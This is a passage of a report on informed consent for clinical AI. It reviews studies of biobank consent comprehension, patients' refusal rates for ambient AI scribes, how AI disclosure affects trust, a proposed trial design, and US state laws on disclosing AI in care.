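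The way staff presented the form greatly affected whether patients replied. When doctors, nurses or administrative staff on the ward explained it in person, the odds of a reply were more than four times as high as when dedicated consent staff did so. Forms sent by post were far less likely to get a reply than those presented in either of these ways. Most questionnaire respondents nevertheless said that written information with a helpline was enough, as would be expected from people who had just answered a letter. Emergency patients were less likely to reply and less likely to agree, and Allenbach and colleagues suggest stress as one reason. A patient who signs an admission form in an emergency department is under the same stress, but she can't take the form home and leave it unanswered.

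### What readers understand

Even people who read a consent form carefully miss much of it. In *Improving biobank consent comprehension*, Beskow, Lin and colleagues (2017) ran a national online experiment that randomly assigned people to read a traditional or a simplified biobank consent form and then take a quiz. After a wrong answer, participants reread the relevant part of the form and answered another question on the same topic.

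The simplified form was no worse than the traditional one, but it was not significantly better for the least educated participants, whom it should have helped most. Rereading and retesting raised scores regardless of the form or the participant's education. According to Kasperbauer and colleagues, the average score was 83%, and only 20% of people answered all 21 questions correctly, even with unlimited time and no distractions.

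Understanding seems to be much worse in a clinic. Kasperbauer and colleagues tested patients who had joined a biobank while waiting to see a doctor or have blood taken. The team had already cut the consent form from over 2,600 words to about 1,200 and added an illustration. The patients got 53% of eleven true-or-false questions right and 25% wrong, and answered "I don't know" to the rest; none of them got all eleven right. The team then added six bullet points on the topics patients had misunderstood and tested a new group, who also scored 53%.

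A score of 53% overstates what patients knew, because guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right. If every wrong answer was a blind guess, about as many right answers were also guesses, and patients knew the answer to only about 28% of the questions. This estimate is rough, since some wrong answers must have come from mistaken beliefs. Most patients took the test some days after signing, so it measured memory as well as understanding. But a patient whose admission form includes an AI clause would need to remember it for at least that long to use it.

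How informed people feel is a poor guide to how much they understand. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026), Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues gave 334 people one of three consent forms for the same stroke-prevention trial and asked them to imagine they were considering joining. Afterwards, 95% felt well or very well informed, but the average score on 14 questions was 71%.

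| Form | Pages | Reading level | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (the original) | 21 | Just below 11th grade | 65.7% |
| Medium | 14 | Below 6th grade | 79.3% |
| Short | 3 | Below 6th grade | 69.3% |

The medium form had simpler words, shorter sentences, and tables of risks. The three-page form was just as easy to read, but its readers did no better than those who had the original 21 pages, and more of them wanted further information about the study procedures. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, the largest randomised study of such forms at the time, likewise found that length and complexity made no difference to comprehension. Plain language seems to help when the form also keeps enough detail for readers to make sense of the facts. The one or two sentences that hospitals give to AI aren't necessarily clear just because they are short.

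### How much a patient has to understand

These results raise an awkward question about what should happen to someone who fails the quiz. Beskow's team included a point only if at least 70% of an expert panel agreed that it was essential. Beskow and Weinfurt (2019) explain in *Exploring understanding of "understanding"* that, by this standard, about a third of American adults could not give valid consent to the biobank even after a second try.

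When the researchers showed the panel this result, many panelists decided that people needed to understand less than they had first thought. "We all kinda backed down," one of them said. About half of those interviewed would let people join a biobank without meeting the standard, often because a biobank carries little risk and has other protections. Some also distinguished what researchers must disclose from what participants must understand, and thought that a biobank could be required to tell people something without having to turn away those who didn't understand it.

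A hospital is even less able to insist that patients understand, because it can't withhold an X-ray from a woman with pneumonia who has misunderstood the software that will help to read it. But the panel was lenient mainly because biobanks carry little risk, and that reason doesn't apply to a chatbot that treats depression. If a hospital offers such a tool, which patients can decline, it should at least make sure they know that no therapist is reading their messages.

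A survey of Dutch blood donors shows how readily people agree to something they have only just heard of. *Attitudes of blood and plasma donors towards biobanking for longitudinal health research* (Joosten, van Dammen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 73% of 409 donors had never heard the word "biobank" or weren't sure whether they had. After the researchers defined the word, 99% said they would definitely or probably let a biobank keep what was left of their donations.

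This result should reassure anyone who fears that unfamiliar terms will scare patients off, but the donors' other answers suggest that one short explanation is not enough for blanket consent. Only 7% would share their material and data with commercial companies, 25% would not allow any link to other records, and 28% would let the biobank store their DNA only on certain conditions. A single yes to the definition would not have revealed these reservations. The donors were also an unusually willing group, since they already gave blood without pay and fewer than 4% of those invited took part. Patients may have similar reservations about AI, much of which comes from commercial vendors.

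### Understanding after an AI disclosure

Very few studies have tested what patients understand after being told about AI in their care. The studies that come closest measure trust, satisfaction or willingness instead.

*The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust* reports five studies of hospital pharmacies in which AI robots, instead of people, prepare intravenous drugs. In the last study, informed consent made patients feel that they understood the robotic service better, and they trusted it more. Their sense of understanding the human service hardly changed. However, the researchers asked patients to rate their own understanding and did not test it. Another study found that patients trusted human pharmacists partly because they wrongly believed they understood what the pharmacists did, which is a good reason not to rely on patients' own ratings.

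*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* compared ways of telling patients that AI had helped to write a message. Participants liked the shortest best: "This message was written by Dr T. with the support of automated tools." The study measured preference rather than understanding, and a patient could take "automated tools" to mean a spelling checker.

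Even the clinicians who explain an AI tool to patients may not know enough about it. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025), a New York study of ambient scribes, found that many of the 18 clinicians were unsure how the system stored or secured patients' data. Of the 103 patients, 80 wanted to know whether mentioning illegal activity in a recorded visit was legally risky, and few doctors could answer that on the spot. The researchers asked patients about their comfort and willingness but did not test their comprehension.

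Research participants should get fuller information than ordinary patients, but they are often told little about AI. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, examined the consent forms of 114 trials involving AI. Of these forms, 58% did not disclose what type of AI the trial used or what it was for, and only 14% were both reasonably short and readable.

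This gap would not be hard to fill, because researchers already test how well patients understand medical procedures. The review *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* describes a trial in which patients who asked a chatbot questions understood the risks of coronary angiography better than those whose doctor explained them. A clinic could also test what patients understand about its use of AI. After the 30-second explanation of its mammogram software, it could ask patients who makes the diagnosis, what the software tends to miss and whether they can have a reading without it. If most of them think the software makes the diagnosis, the clinic needs a better explanation, even if they are satisfied with the current one.

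### Whether patients can act on what they know

A patient may understand that software is calculating her sepsis risk but be unable to stop it, or have the right to refuse an AI scribe without knowing that she can. Pew asked people how much say they had over whether providers used AI in their healthcare. Of those asked, 53% said not too much or none, 16% said some, 17% said quite a bit or a great deal, and 14% weren't sure. White adults were more likely to feel they had little or no say (60%) than Black (43%), Asian (42%) or Hispanic adults (40%).

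These are impressions, and many people can't have had much to base them on, since 46% didn't know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care. Some of those who feel they have a say may never have tried to use it. People's preferences are clearer, with 63% wanting more say, 21% comfortable with the say they have, and 16% unsure.

"More say" could range from a box on a form to a question at every appointment. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* shows how far patients disagree about this. In late 2022, researchers ran three online focus groups in which 42 people typed their answers over two days. They discussed four tools: a smartwatch that checks heart rhythm, a stethoscope that classifies murmurs, a monitor for use after a heart attack, and a sepsis predictor for surgical patients.

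Some participants thought that their agreement to treatment already covered AI. One wrote, "I could not care less," and saw no difference between AI and any other computer system a doctor uses. Others valued consent but were happy to give it once, in broad terms. Others thought consent mattered for particular uses, especially if the hospital might share personal information with outside companies, and mattered less when their own care team used the tool to treat them. Some wanted to be asked every time AI analysed their data.

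The researchers did not count how many people held each view, so we don't know which was most common. Participants came from a registry of research volunteers, and 34 of the 42 had at least a bachelor's degree. The question was about consent for AI to analyse their data, and some answers seem to be more about privacy than treatment.

Although 28 of the 42 participants rated it important or very important to take part in decisions about using AI, one doubted being qualified to make them. That person wanted to know whether and how the care team was using AI, but would leave the choice to the team. Notice is enough for such a patient, who doesn't want to make the decision that a consent form requires.

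Kathiramalai and colleagues counted patients' preferences at the English fracture clinic, but only for ambient scribes. Of 54 patients, 24 wanted to give consent every time the doctor used one, 12 at every visit, and six once for all future visits. The other 12 preferred that the doctor not use one. A scribe normally runs once per visit, so the first two answers mean nearly the same thing, and two-thirds of the patients chose one of them. The same patients might be content to be asked only once about software that reads X-rays, since it doesn't record their voices.

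At least with an AI scribe, a hospital doesn't need to know which view is most common. The doctor can ask at the start of each visit, and a patient who doesn't care loses only a few seconds. If the doctor relies on the admission form instead, a patient who wanted to be asked may find out only after the software has recorded her.

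## How fuller information changes patients' choices

A patient who agrees to a short, general request may refuse once she hears the details. If so, her first answer did not cover everything in the request, and a hospital that relies on it is assuming permission she would not have given had she known the details. Researchers have studied this mainly in biobanks, by asking people for open-ended consent and then describing particular studies to them. A few have since used a similar method to study consent to clinical AI.

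### Biobank donors who hear about particular studies

In June 2014, researchers asked a national sample of US adults whether they would give tissue and medical information to a hypothetical biobank "for any research study that it allows, without further consent from me". *The moral concerns of biobank donors* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) calls this blanket consent. But respondents also read that a committee would check whether each study was well designed, protected their privacy and would help society. That oversight makes the arrangement closer to broad consent.

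Of the 1,593 people who answered, 68% agreed to give open-ended consent for a biobank to use their samples. The researchers then explained that some studies might conflict with donors' religious, cultural or philosophical beliefs. They described seven kinds of research and asked, for each one, whether people would still give open-ended consent if the biobank might use their samples for it.

| Possible use of the samples | Willing to give open-ended consent |
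|---|---|
| None mentioned | 68% |
| Making stem cells with the donor's genetic code | 70.1% |
| Growing human kidneys or other organs in pigs | 64.2% |
| Tracing the evolution of ethnic groups | 64.0% |
| Finding genes that make some people more violent | 58.1% |
| Making vaccines against new biological weapons | 56.5% |
| Developing patents and profits for companies | 55.2% |
| Developing safer and more effective abortion methods | 49.5% |

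The small rise for stem cells could be due to chance, but the six falls were statistically significant. Of the 1,083 people who had first accepted a consent covering all seven cases, 762 (70%) were unwilling in at least one of them.

The 70% figure somewhat overstates how many people firmly changed their minds. Respondents had seven opportunities to refuse, and the researchers split a six-point scale in the middle, so a person who moved from four to three counted as unwilling. Some descriptions also included a reason to worry, such as the one about violence, which added that the findings might increase prejudice. In an earlier survey of 683 Michigan residents, Tomlinson, Kaplowitz and Faulkner found a much smaller effect. More than 85% remained willing to donate after reading about contentious research, though they were less confident in their decision.

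The national survey also asked people what they thought of five consent policies, each presented with its drawbacks. *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) reports the results.

| Policy | Unacceptable | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended consent | 43.6% | 37.8% |
| The same, with a warning that some research may raise moral concerns | 28.1% | 4.2% |
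| The same, with information on current studies and a right to withdraw | 29.2% | 6.2% |
| The same, but donors can rule out listed types of research | 34.9% | 6.8% |
| Consent to each study | 43.0% | 45.0% |

People disliked both extremes, and a simple warning made open-ended consent acceptable to many more of them. The warning let donors decide with the possible objections in mind, though it gave them no new powers. A hospital could cheaply do the same by naming the AI uses patients are most likely to object to.

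Respondents rated the policies just after reading about seven troubling uses, which probably made open-ended consent look worse. Even so, a third of those who had been willing to give open-ended consent called it an unacceptable policy. People may therefore sign a form that they do not think an institution should offer, so a high signing rate is weak evidence that patients approve of the policy.

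A much larger experiment suggests that changing the consent model by itself makes little difference to patients' willingness to take part. Researchers at eleven US healthcare systems randomly assigned patients to one of three descriptions of a biobank: tiered consent with controlled access to data, broad consent with controlled access, or broad consent with open data sharing. After weighting to match the population, 66% of the 13,000 who replied said they would take part, and willingness did not differ between the groups. Among the 5,737 respondents with young children, 55% would enrol their youngest child, and again willingness did not differ between the groups. Only 15.8% of eligible patients replied, so the 66% may not hold for the rest.

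The two sets of results are compatible. Each patient in the larger experiment saw only one arrangement, with nothing to compare it to, whereas many people in McGuire's trial changed their answers once they saw all the options. The three descriptions also differed in who controlled the samples and data, while the national survey varied what researchers might do with them. A hospital that replaced its general AI clause with tick-boxes might therefore get about the same rate of agreement, unless it also told patients what the tools do.

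### Patients who hear more about an ambient scribe

Lawrence and colleagues made a similar comparison with AI in patients' own care. Their New York study included 103 NYU Langone Health patients who reported having had a visit with an ambient scribe. After a brief description of the technology, 84 of them (81.6%) agreed to its use. When the researchers added details about its AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55.3%) agreed.

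The net loss was 27 patients, or 32% of those who had first agreed. The number who withdrew could be higher, because some patients who first refused may have later agreed. If all 19 of them did, 46 of the original 84 (55%) must have withdrawn. The true figure is probably close to 27, since few people who had already refused would agree after learning about data storage and corporate involvement.

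A general consent form usually gives patients less information than even a brief description of the scribe, so these figures should concern any hospital that relies on one. But the figures come from a small and unusual group. Lawrence and colleagues recruited patients through a commercial research app and paid them $30 for an hour-long survey. The patients' average age was 37, and about four-fifths had at least a college degree. Some of the questions were hypothetical, and the patients did not have a doctor waiting for their answers.

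On the other hand, these patients were already familiar with the subject. NYU Langone requires clinicians to get verbal consent at each visit, so many of those who refused after the longer description had presumably agreed when a doctor asked them at an actual visit.

The longer description added several facts at once, so the totals don't show which put people off. Patients' other answers suggest it was the handling of their data. Of the 103 patients, 61 did not want the vendor to have their data, and 101 said knowing who could access the recordings was important or very important to their decision. Almost as many said the same about where the audio went and how the hospital and vendor would use it.

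Patients' comfort also varied by task, with 63.1% comfortable with the tool writing routine notes, 42.7% with AI-supported treatment plans and 30.1% with AI-supported diagnosis. One product might combine note-writing and diagnosis, though only about half as many patients were comfortable with the second. One physician complained that the scribe, which was supposed to take dictation, had given a patient a diagnosis the physician didn't think the patient had. A patient who agrees to note-taking hasn't agreed to diagnosis, and she wouldn't learn about it from a clause that names only "AI transcription."

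The subject of the visit mattered too. About a third of patients said they would be more likely to censor themselves when discussing mental health, two-fifths when discussing sexual health, and half when discussing illicit activity. A patient who accepts the scribe for a routine check-up may want it off when she returns about depression. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that patients could accept it only for some kinds of visit. They also recommend that, for now, hospitals keep consent to ambient scribes separate from general consent to treatment.

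### How often patients refuse in practice

Far fewer patients seem to refuse when a doctor asks them in the clinic. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners, 141 of whom used an ambient scribe. Of these, 89 routinely asked for consent, and the doctors reported that no more than 10% of patients declined. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* describes a small palliative care pilot in which two resident doctors got consent in all 21 cases where they used or tried to use the tool. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, in which under 0.5% of patients refused across more than 2.5 million uses.

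The table sets these figures beside survey answers, including those of patients at the English fracture clinic that Kathiramalai and colleagues studied.

| Setting | Type of evidence | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| NYU Langone, longer description | Survey answers | 45% |
| English fracture clinic | Patients who said they were unlikely to opt in | 24% |
| NYU Langone, brief description | Survey answers | 18% |
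| British general practice | Doctors' reports | 10% or less |
| Palliative care pilot | Requests to patients | 0 of 21 |
| Kaiser Permanente | Evaluation of the scribe in use | Under 0.5% |

The pilot is weak evidence because 21 agreements in a row are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 13%. Kaiser's figure is far more precise, but the health system informed patients with signs or a verbal explanation, so some who didn't refuse may not have known they had a choice, as with the opt-out at BioVU, Vanderbilt's biobank.

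Doctors also influence these rates by choosing whom to ask. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* found that some physicians avoided introducing the scribe in certain visits. At NYU Langone, some clinicians used a "gut feeling" to guess which patients wouldn't like it. If nobody asks those patients, the rates leave out their likely refusals. A patient who agrees at the start and later asks the doctor to turn the scribe off may not be counted as a refusal either.

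Social pressure probably lowers the rate further. One NYU physician asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Some doctors there and one patient wanted front-desk staff to ask instead, and the patient thought people would then feel less pressure to say yes. In the fracture clinic, 19 of 54 patients would be more likely to consent if a doctor recommended it, six would be less likely, and the other 29 would be unaffected.

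Neither the survey answers nor the clinic figures reliably show what patients want, though. People often object in a questionnaire to something they accept from someone they trust, and a familiar doctor gives them a good reason to accept it. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers don't always match what donors do, but add that real decisions aren't necessarily more accurate, because people may feel pressure to donate or find the forms overwhelming. Both points apply to patients too. The rate of informed refusal for scribes is probably between Kaiser's half a per cent and the 45% in the NYU survey, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

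All these rates are for scribes, which a patient can decline with almost no effect on her care. They are a poor guide to how many patients would refuse software that reads scans, since refusing it might mean a slower or less accurate diagnosis.

### What mentioning AI costs

Hospitals have some reason to worry that disclosure will make patients think less of their care. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* reports an experiment in which 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System rated replies to messages from invented patients about a routine refill, a drug's side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, wrote the others. The researchers labelled each reply as AI-written or human-written, or left it unlabelled, and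 some of the labels were deliberately false.

Participants preferred the AI's replies, rating them 0.30 points higher than human replies for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for making the reader feel cared for, on a five-point scale. But satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when replies were labelled as AI rather than human, regardless of who had written them. This difference was small, with 78% of participants satisfied with replies labelled as AI and 82% with those labelled as human. It did not vary significantly with the seriousness of the topic.

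People were about as satisfied with unlabelled replies as with replies labelled as human-written, probably because they assume a person wrote a message unless told otherwise. A hospital that leaves AI-drafted messages unlabelled therefore benefits from a mistaken belief. This weakens the case for omitting the label, even though patients are slightly happier without it.

The effect was larger in an experiment about choosing a doctor. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) showed 1,762 US adults a short profile of a doctor with average experience, varying only what it disclosed about AI. They then measured how strongly people intended to seek the doctor's help, on a scale from 0 to 1.

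| What the profile disclosed | Average intention to seek help |
|---|---|
| The doctor does not use AI | 0.63 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.50 |
| The doctor uses AI moderately | 0.34 |
| The doctor uses AI extensively | 0.30 |

The profiles gave ChatGPT as an example of the AI and linked it to evaluating symptoms and deciding on treatments. Many readers may have pictured a doctor typing their symptoms into a public chatbot, which is quite different from a radiologist using a tested image reader. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to doctors using chatbots than of how they respond to most hospital AI.

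In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for fictional family doctors, without naming an AI product. Willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 out of 5 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.32 when the doctor used it for administration, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment. Participants also rated doctors who used AI for any of these purposes as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic than those whose advertisements didn't mention it. The differences between the three uses were not statistically significant.

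People knew almost nothing about these doctors, so one fact could strongly affect their opinions. Patients may judge their own doctors differently. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that learning about AI would not change their opinion of their doctor. Some said they would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with new technology.

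More information can also make people more willing to accept AI. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, asked 340 patients to choose between pairs of labels for an invented smartwatch app that detects an irregular heart rhythm. Adding that a clinician would check the results made people 18 percentage points more likely to choose an app. The increase was 16 points for an explanation of what the AI added to usual care, 15 for good rather than poor performance, 13 for regulatory approval, and 11 for asking people to opt in to data sharing instead of making them opt out.

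Patients with low reading health literacy responded much less to some of these facts. Better performance raised their acceptance by 8 points, compared with 21 for patients with high literacy, and regulatory approval raised it by 6 points, compared with 20. A detailed label may therefore mainly help patients who already find medical information easy to use, which is a reason for staff to explain the facts aloud.

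*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 3,000 US adults. Participants chose between imaginary visits in which AI diagnosed a rash from a photograph. They were 18 points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present, and 32 points more likely if the AI outperformed a specialist than if it did worse than a general practitioner. FDA approval added 11 points, and certification by the local hospital added 8. Every visit used AI, so the experiment can't show how many people would have preferred a visit without it.

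Participants in that experiment were no less likely to choose AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients than AI with no description of its training data. They may have assumed the worst when given no information, or they may not have seen why the bias mattered. Telling them that the data represented the US population made them 12 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, so hospitals with representative data gain nothing by withholding that information.

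Patients can also become more willing to accept AI without being better informed about it. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* reports an experiment in which 47.1% of respondents chose an AI clinic over a human doctor. Proof that the AI was more accurate than specialists increased the odds of choosing it by 48%. But the odds also rose by 25% when the patient's doctor presented the clinic as the usual choice and mentioned that the nurse had already found appointments, though neither statement contained facts about how well the AI worked. A high rate of consent may therefore result from persuasion, and doesn't show that patients were well informed.

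### Whether the details were material or alarming

The fall in agreement at NYU Langone could mean that the extra details were material to patients' decisions, or that the wording alarmed people about a harmless tool. The size of the fall doesn't show which is true because, as Hatherley argues, the number of people who would react to a fact does not by itself create a duty to disclose it. People's reasons for reacting are better evidence.

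In the biobank survey, many reactions matched people's values. After adjusting for other differences, De Vries and colleagues found that the odds of accepting the abortion-related use were less than a tenth as high among people who thought abortion should always be illegal as among those who thought it should always be legal. Alarm at the descriptions would not explain this pattern, because it should have affected people similarly whatever their views on abortion. It should also have made people less willing when they read the stem-cell description, which did not happen. The reaction to the commercial use is harder to interpret, because people of all political views reacted against it. They may have shared an objection to profit or disliked the wording.

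The NYU patients' comments also suggest that they were reacting to the facts. One was uncomfortable with a for-profit AI company having access to visit recordings, and others asked who would store the recordings and where. A physician reacted the same way after the product team explained that it would store recordings for up to a year and study the transcripts to improve the technology. Doctors can save time with a scribe, so this physician had little reason to look for faults in it.

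But some of the experiments do suggest that people react with alarm. Reis and colleagues found that people rated doctors lower even for using AI in administrative work, which has little to do with the quality of a diagnosis. In Chen and Cui's experiment, the gap between no mention of AI and moderate use was four times the gap between moderate and extensive use. If people had been weighing the risks of AI, they should have cared more about how heavily the doctor relied on it. A physician at NYU said some patients there were suspicious simply because the doctor had asked, and recalled hearing the question "Why do you have to ask me about this?"

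If unfamiliarity caused the alarm, experience and knowledge should both reduce it. Chen and Cui found that people who used AI more often were less put off by a doctor who used it. People who said they knew more about AI were slightly more put off, though this could be chance. Self-reported knowledge is a weak measure, but the result does not support the idea that better-informed patients would stop objecting.

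In the experiments that point most clearly to alarm, participants were told little more than that a doctor used AI. They had to guess what the AI did and how well, and some would have guessed wrong. The NYU patients heard specific facts about the scribe, and 59% of them didn't want to share data with the vendor, which could by itself explain a fall of 26 percentage points. Materiality therefore seems the better explanation for much of the fall. Alarm may still explain part of it, because a longer description can make a routine tool sound dangerous.

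It is also possible that the brief description made patients too comfortable. The two wordings produced different answers, but the comparison doesn't show which one misled patients, so a hospital can't assume that the wording more patients agreed to is neutral.

When information about an AI tool alarms patients, the hospital should usually explain the tool better. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that it could add how well the tool works and who checks it, if those facts are reassuring.

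### How a trial could tell them apart

Researchers could test the two explanations by varying the facts and the wording separately. A hospital could randomly assign patients to one of two policies for recordings from an ambient scribe. The vendor would either delete each recording within a day or keep it for a year and use it to improve the product. Half the patients under each policy would get a plain description, and half would get a more cautionary one with the same facts. The hospital would have to follow the policy it described to each patient, so that nobody consented based on false information.

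| Finding | If the facts are material | If the wording causes alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the vendor's policy | More refusals when it keeps recordings | Little difference |
| Effect of the wording | Little difference | More refusals after the cautionary version |
| Patients' earlier views on sharing data with companies | Strongly predict who refuses | Predict little |
| After staff correct misunderstandings | Most refusals stand | Many refusals are reversed |

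If both explanations are partly true, the trial would show roughly how much each contributes. If 10% of patients refused under the deletion policy and 15% under the other, the researchers would need about 700 patients under each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same 1,400 patients would also be enough to detect an equally large effect of the wording. A hospital with a busy outpatient department could recruit them in a few weeks.

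The trial should take place before real visits, with someone other than the doctor asking for consent. Patients' answers would then have consequences, which would avoid the surveys' main weakness, and patients would feel less of the pressure that makes clinic figures hard to interpret. Clinicians would have to offer the scribe to every eligible patient, including those they expected to refuse.

A week later, a researcher could check what each patient had understood, correct any mistakes and ask what she wanted for her next visit. This should include patients who agreed as well as those who refused, because either choice can rest on an equally serious misunderstanding of the scribe. One patient might agree because she thinks the recording never leaves the room, while another might refuse because she thinks the scribe will diagnose her.

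## What the law requires beyond general consent

In California, a hospital that uses an ambient scribe generally needs permission from everyone in the room, because state law restricts the recording of private conversations. But it can generally run a sepsis alert on a patient without telling her. Informed consent law has little to do with either result. Lawmakers have written separate rules for particular uses of AI, and most of those rules require notice.

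Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) lists more than 280 bills on health AI in American states in the first half of 2026, of which 33 became law in 22 states. Many of the new laws concern insurers or companion chatbots, and only seven, in six states, regulate AI in clinical care.

### Why informed consent law rarely covers AI

Cohen concluded that doctors seldom have to tell patients about decision support, because courts have limited the duty to disclose to the treatment, its risks and the alternatives. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, reach the same conclusion about ambient scribes. Informed consent doctrine typically applies to procedures and treatments, and transcribing a conversation is neither. Current scribes also play no part in the doctor's decisions. That reasoning would be weaker for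 a scribe that suggested diagnoses, as a physician at NYU Langone complained one had done.

The doctrine also works mainly through lawsuits after an injury. A patient usually has to show that a risk her doctor didn't mention harmed her. Someone who recovers well and then learns that software read her scan has no claim. Gerke and Simon point out that doctors who have no duty to explain a scribe's errors also have less reason to learn about them, so they may be unable to answer a patient who asks.

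### California and Texas

California's Assembly Bill 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers' AI-Generated Patient Communications*. It applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about a patient's clinical information (AGORA, *California Assembly Bill 3030*, 2024). Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay on screen throughout an online chat or video, and play at both the start and end of an audio message.

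This law requires the disclaimer to accompany the message, so a clause on an admission form can't satisfy it. No disclaimer is needed if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message, or if the message concerns only administrative matters such as appointments and bills. UC San Diego Health therefore does more than the statute requires when it labels portal messages that a doctor has approved. The statute sets no standard for the review, so a doctor who skims a draft seems to be as exempt as one who checks it against the patient's record.

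Texas law covers the advice that clinicians receive from AI. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record. They must review the records that the AI creates and tell patients that they use it. In California, human review removes the duty to disclose, but Texas requires both. The Texas law covers the software that marks X-rays and probably the sepsis alert, but not a scribe that only takes notes.

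The one-sentence disclosure duty does not specify when or how the practitioner must tell patients, so a line on an admission form might be enough. It has no exception for emergencies. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one. The duty falls on individual practitioners, some of whom don't know which AI tools their practice uses.

A second Texas law, the AI governance act HB 149 (Texas Legislature, *Business and Commerce Code*, 2025), has applied since January 2026. A provider that uses AI "in relation to" a health service or treatment must tell the patient by the day the service is first provided, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, but it can be a link to a web page.

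It is unclear which tools this law covers. It applies whenever a provider uses AI in relation to care, but the required disclosure is that the patient is "interacting with" an AI system. Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as covering care in which the patient interacts with AI. On that reading, a provider must disclose the use of a chatbot but not of a sepsis alert, which the patient doesn't interact with. A broader reading, covering any AI used in relation to care, would include both and seems closer to the purpose of a clause written specifically for healthcare.

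As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025) would have let providers make the disclosure through "entry waiver forms". Legislators dropped that clause, but the final text doesn't forbid the practice, and a form signed on the first day of care would meet the deadline. Texas may therefore accept a blanket notice. If a hospital installs a new tool two years later, it could argue that the old form still covers the patient, while the patient could argue that each new treatment requires a new notice. The act gives patients no right to sue. The attorney general enforces it, and a provider that corrects a violation within 60 days of a warning avoids a penalty.

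### Therapy and note-taking

Lawmakers have set the strictest consent requirements for therapy. A 2025 Illinois law requires therapists to get written consent before using AI to support a session that is recorded or transcribed. Manatt Health describes the law as the framework for much of the later legislation. Accepting broad terms of use, or a similar document that describes AI alongside unrelated information, does not count as consent under the law. An admission form that covers AI along with billing and the patient's valuables closely fits that description. The law is probably the most direct rejection of blanket consent in American AI law, although it applies only to therapy.

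Three states passed consent rules in 2026. Since July, a mental health professional in Maine who uses AI to record or transcribe a session must first tell the client in writing what the tool is for and how the session data will be stored, retained, used for training and deleted. Colorado has required written consent for AI recording or transcription of psychotherapy since August. Rhode Island's rule, in force since June, covers AI companions and tools that simulate emotional attachment, when a therapist uses them in a recorded or transcribed session.

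Arizona's rule is broader because it applies whether or not anything is recorded. From January 2027, behavioural health professionals there must obtain and document informed consent before any service that involves AI, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026).

Maine and Colorado bar licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients, even if the client agrees. This is much the same position as that of Spector-Bagdady and London, who argue that consent can't make up for a lack of evidence that a tool is safe. But a permanent ban goes further than their argument, because evidence can improve. A therapist in Maine probably couldn't offer even the effective depression chatbot that Stein and colleagues describe.

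Outside therapy, the 2026 laws require much less. Louisiana and Rhode Island now require providers to notify patients when AI records or documents a visit. South County Health, in Rhode Island, goes further than this rule by seeking consent to the scribe in clause 11 of its form. Most of the year's new chatbot laws also require operators to tell users they are dealing with AI, but not to get their consent.

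Colorado also scaled back a broader duty to inform people. Its 2024 AI law would have required notice of many high-risk systems, but the legislature replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Manatt Health reports that the new version exempts providers covered by HIPAA from most of its requirements. Organisations it still covers can usually post the notice prominently on a public website.

### Permission to record

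Recording laws protect conversations, so they can apply to an AI scribe even if it has no influence on treatment. Federal law and most states generally allow one participant to record a conversation, so the doctor's agreement is enough. California, Pennsylvania and Washington are among the states that generally require everyone's consent. HIPAA lets a vendor process patients' information on a hospital's behalf, but it doesn't override these stricter state rules.

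Consent to recording can be very simple. In Washington, a participant obtains it by announcing, in any reasonably effective way, that recording is about to begin, as long as the announcement is also recorded. A patient who hears this and keeps talking has legally consented. In practice, this is close to just notifying her, although she can object before the visit begins.

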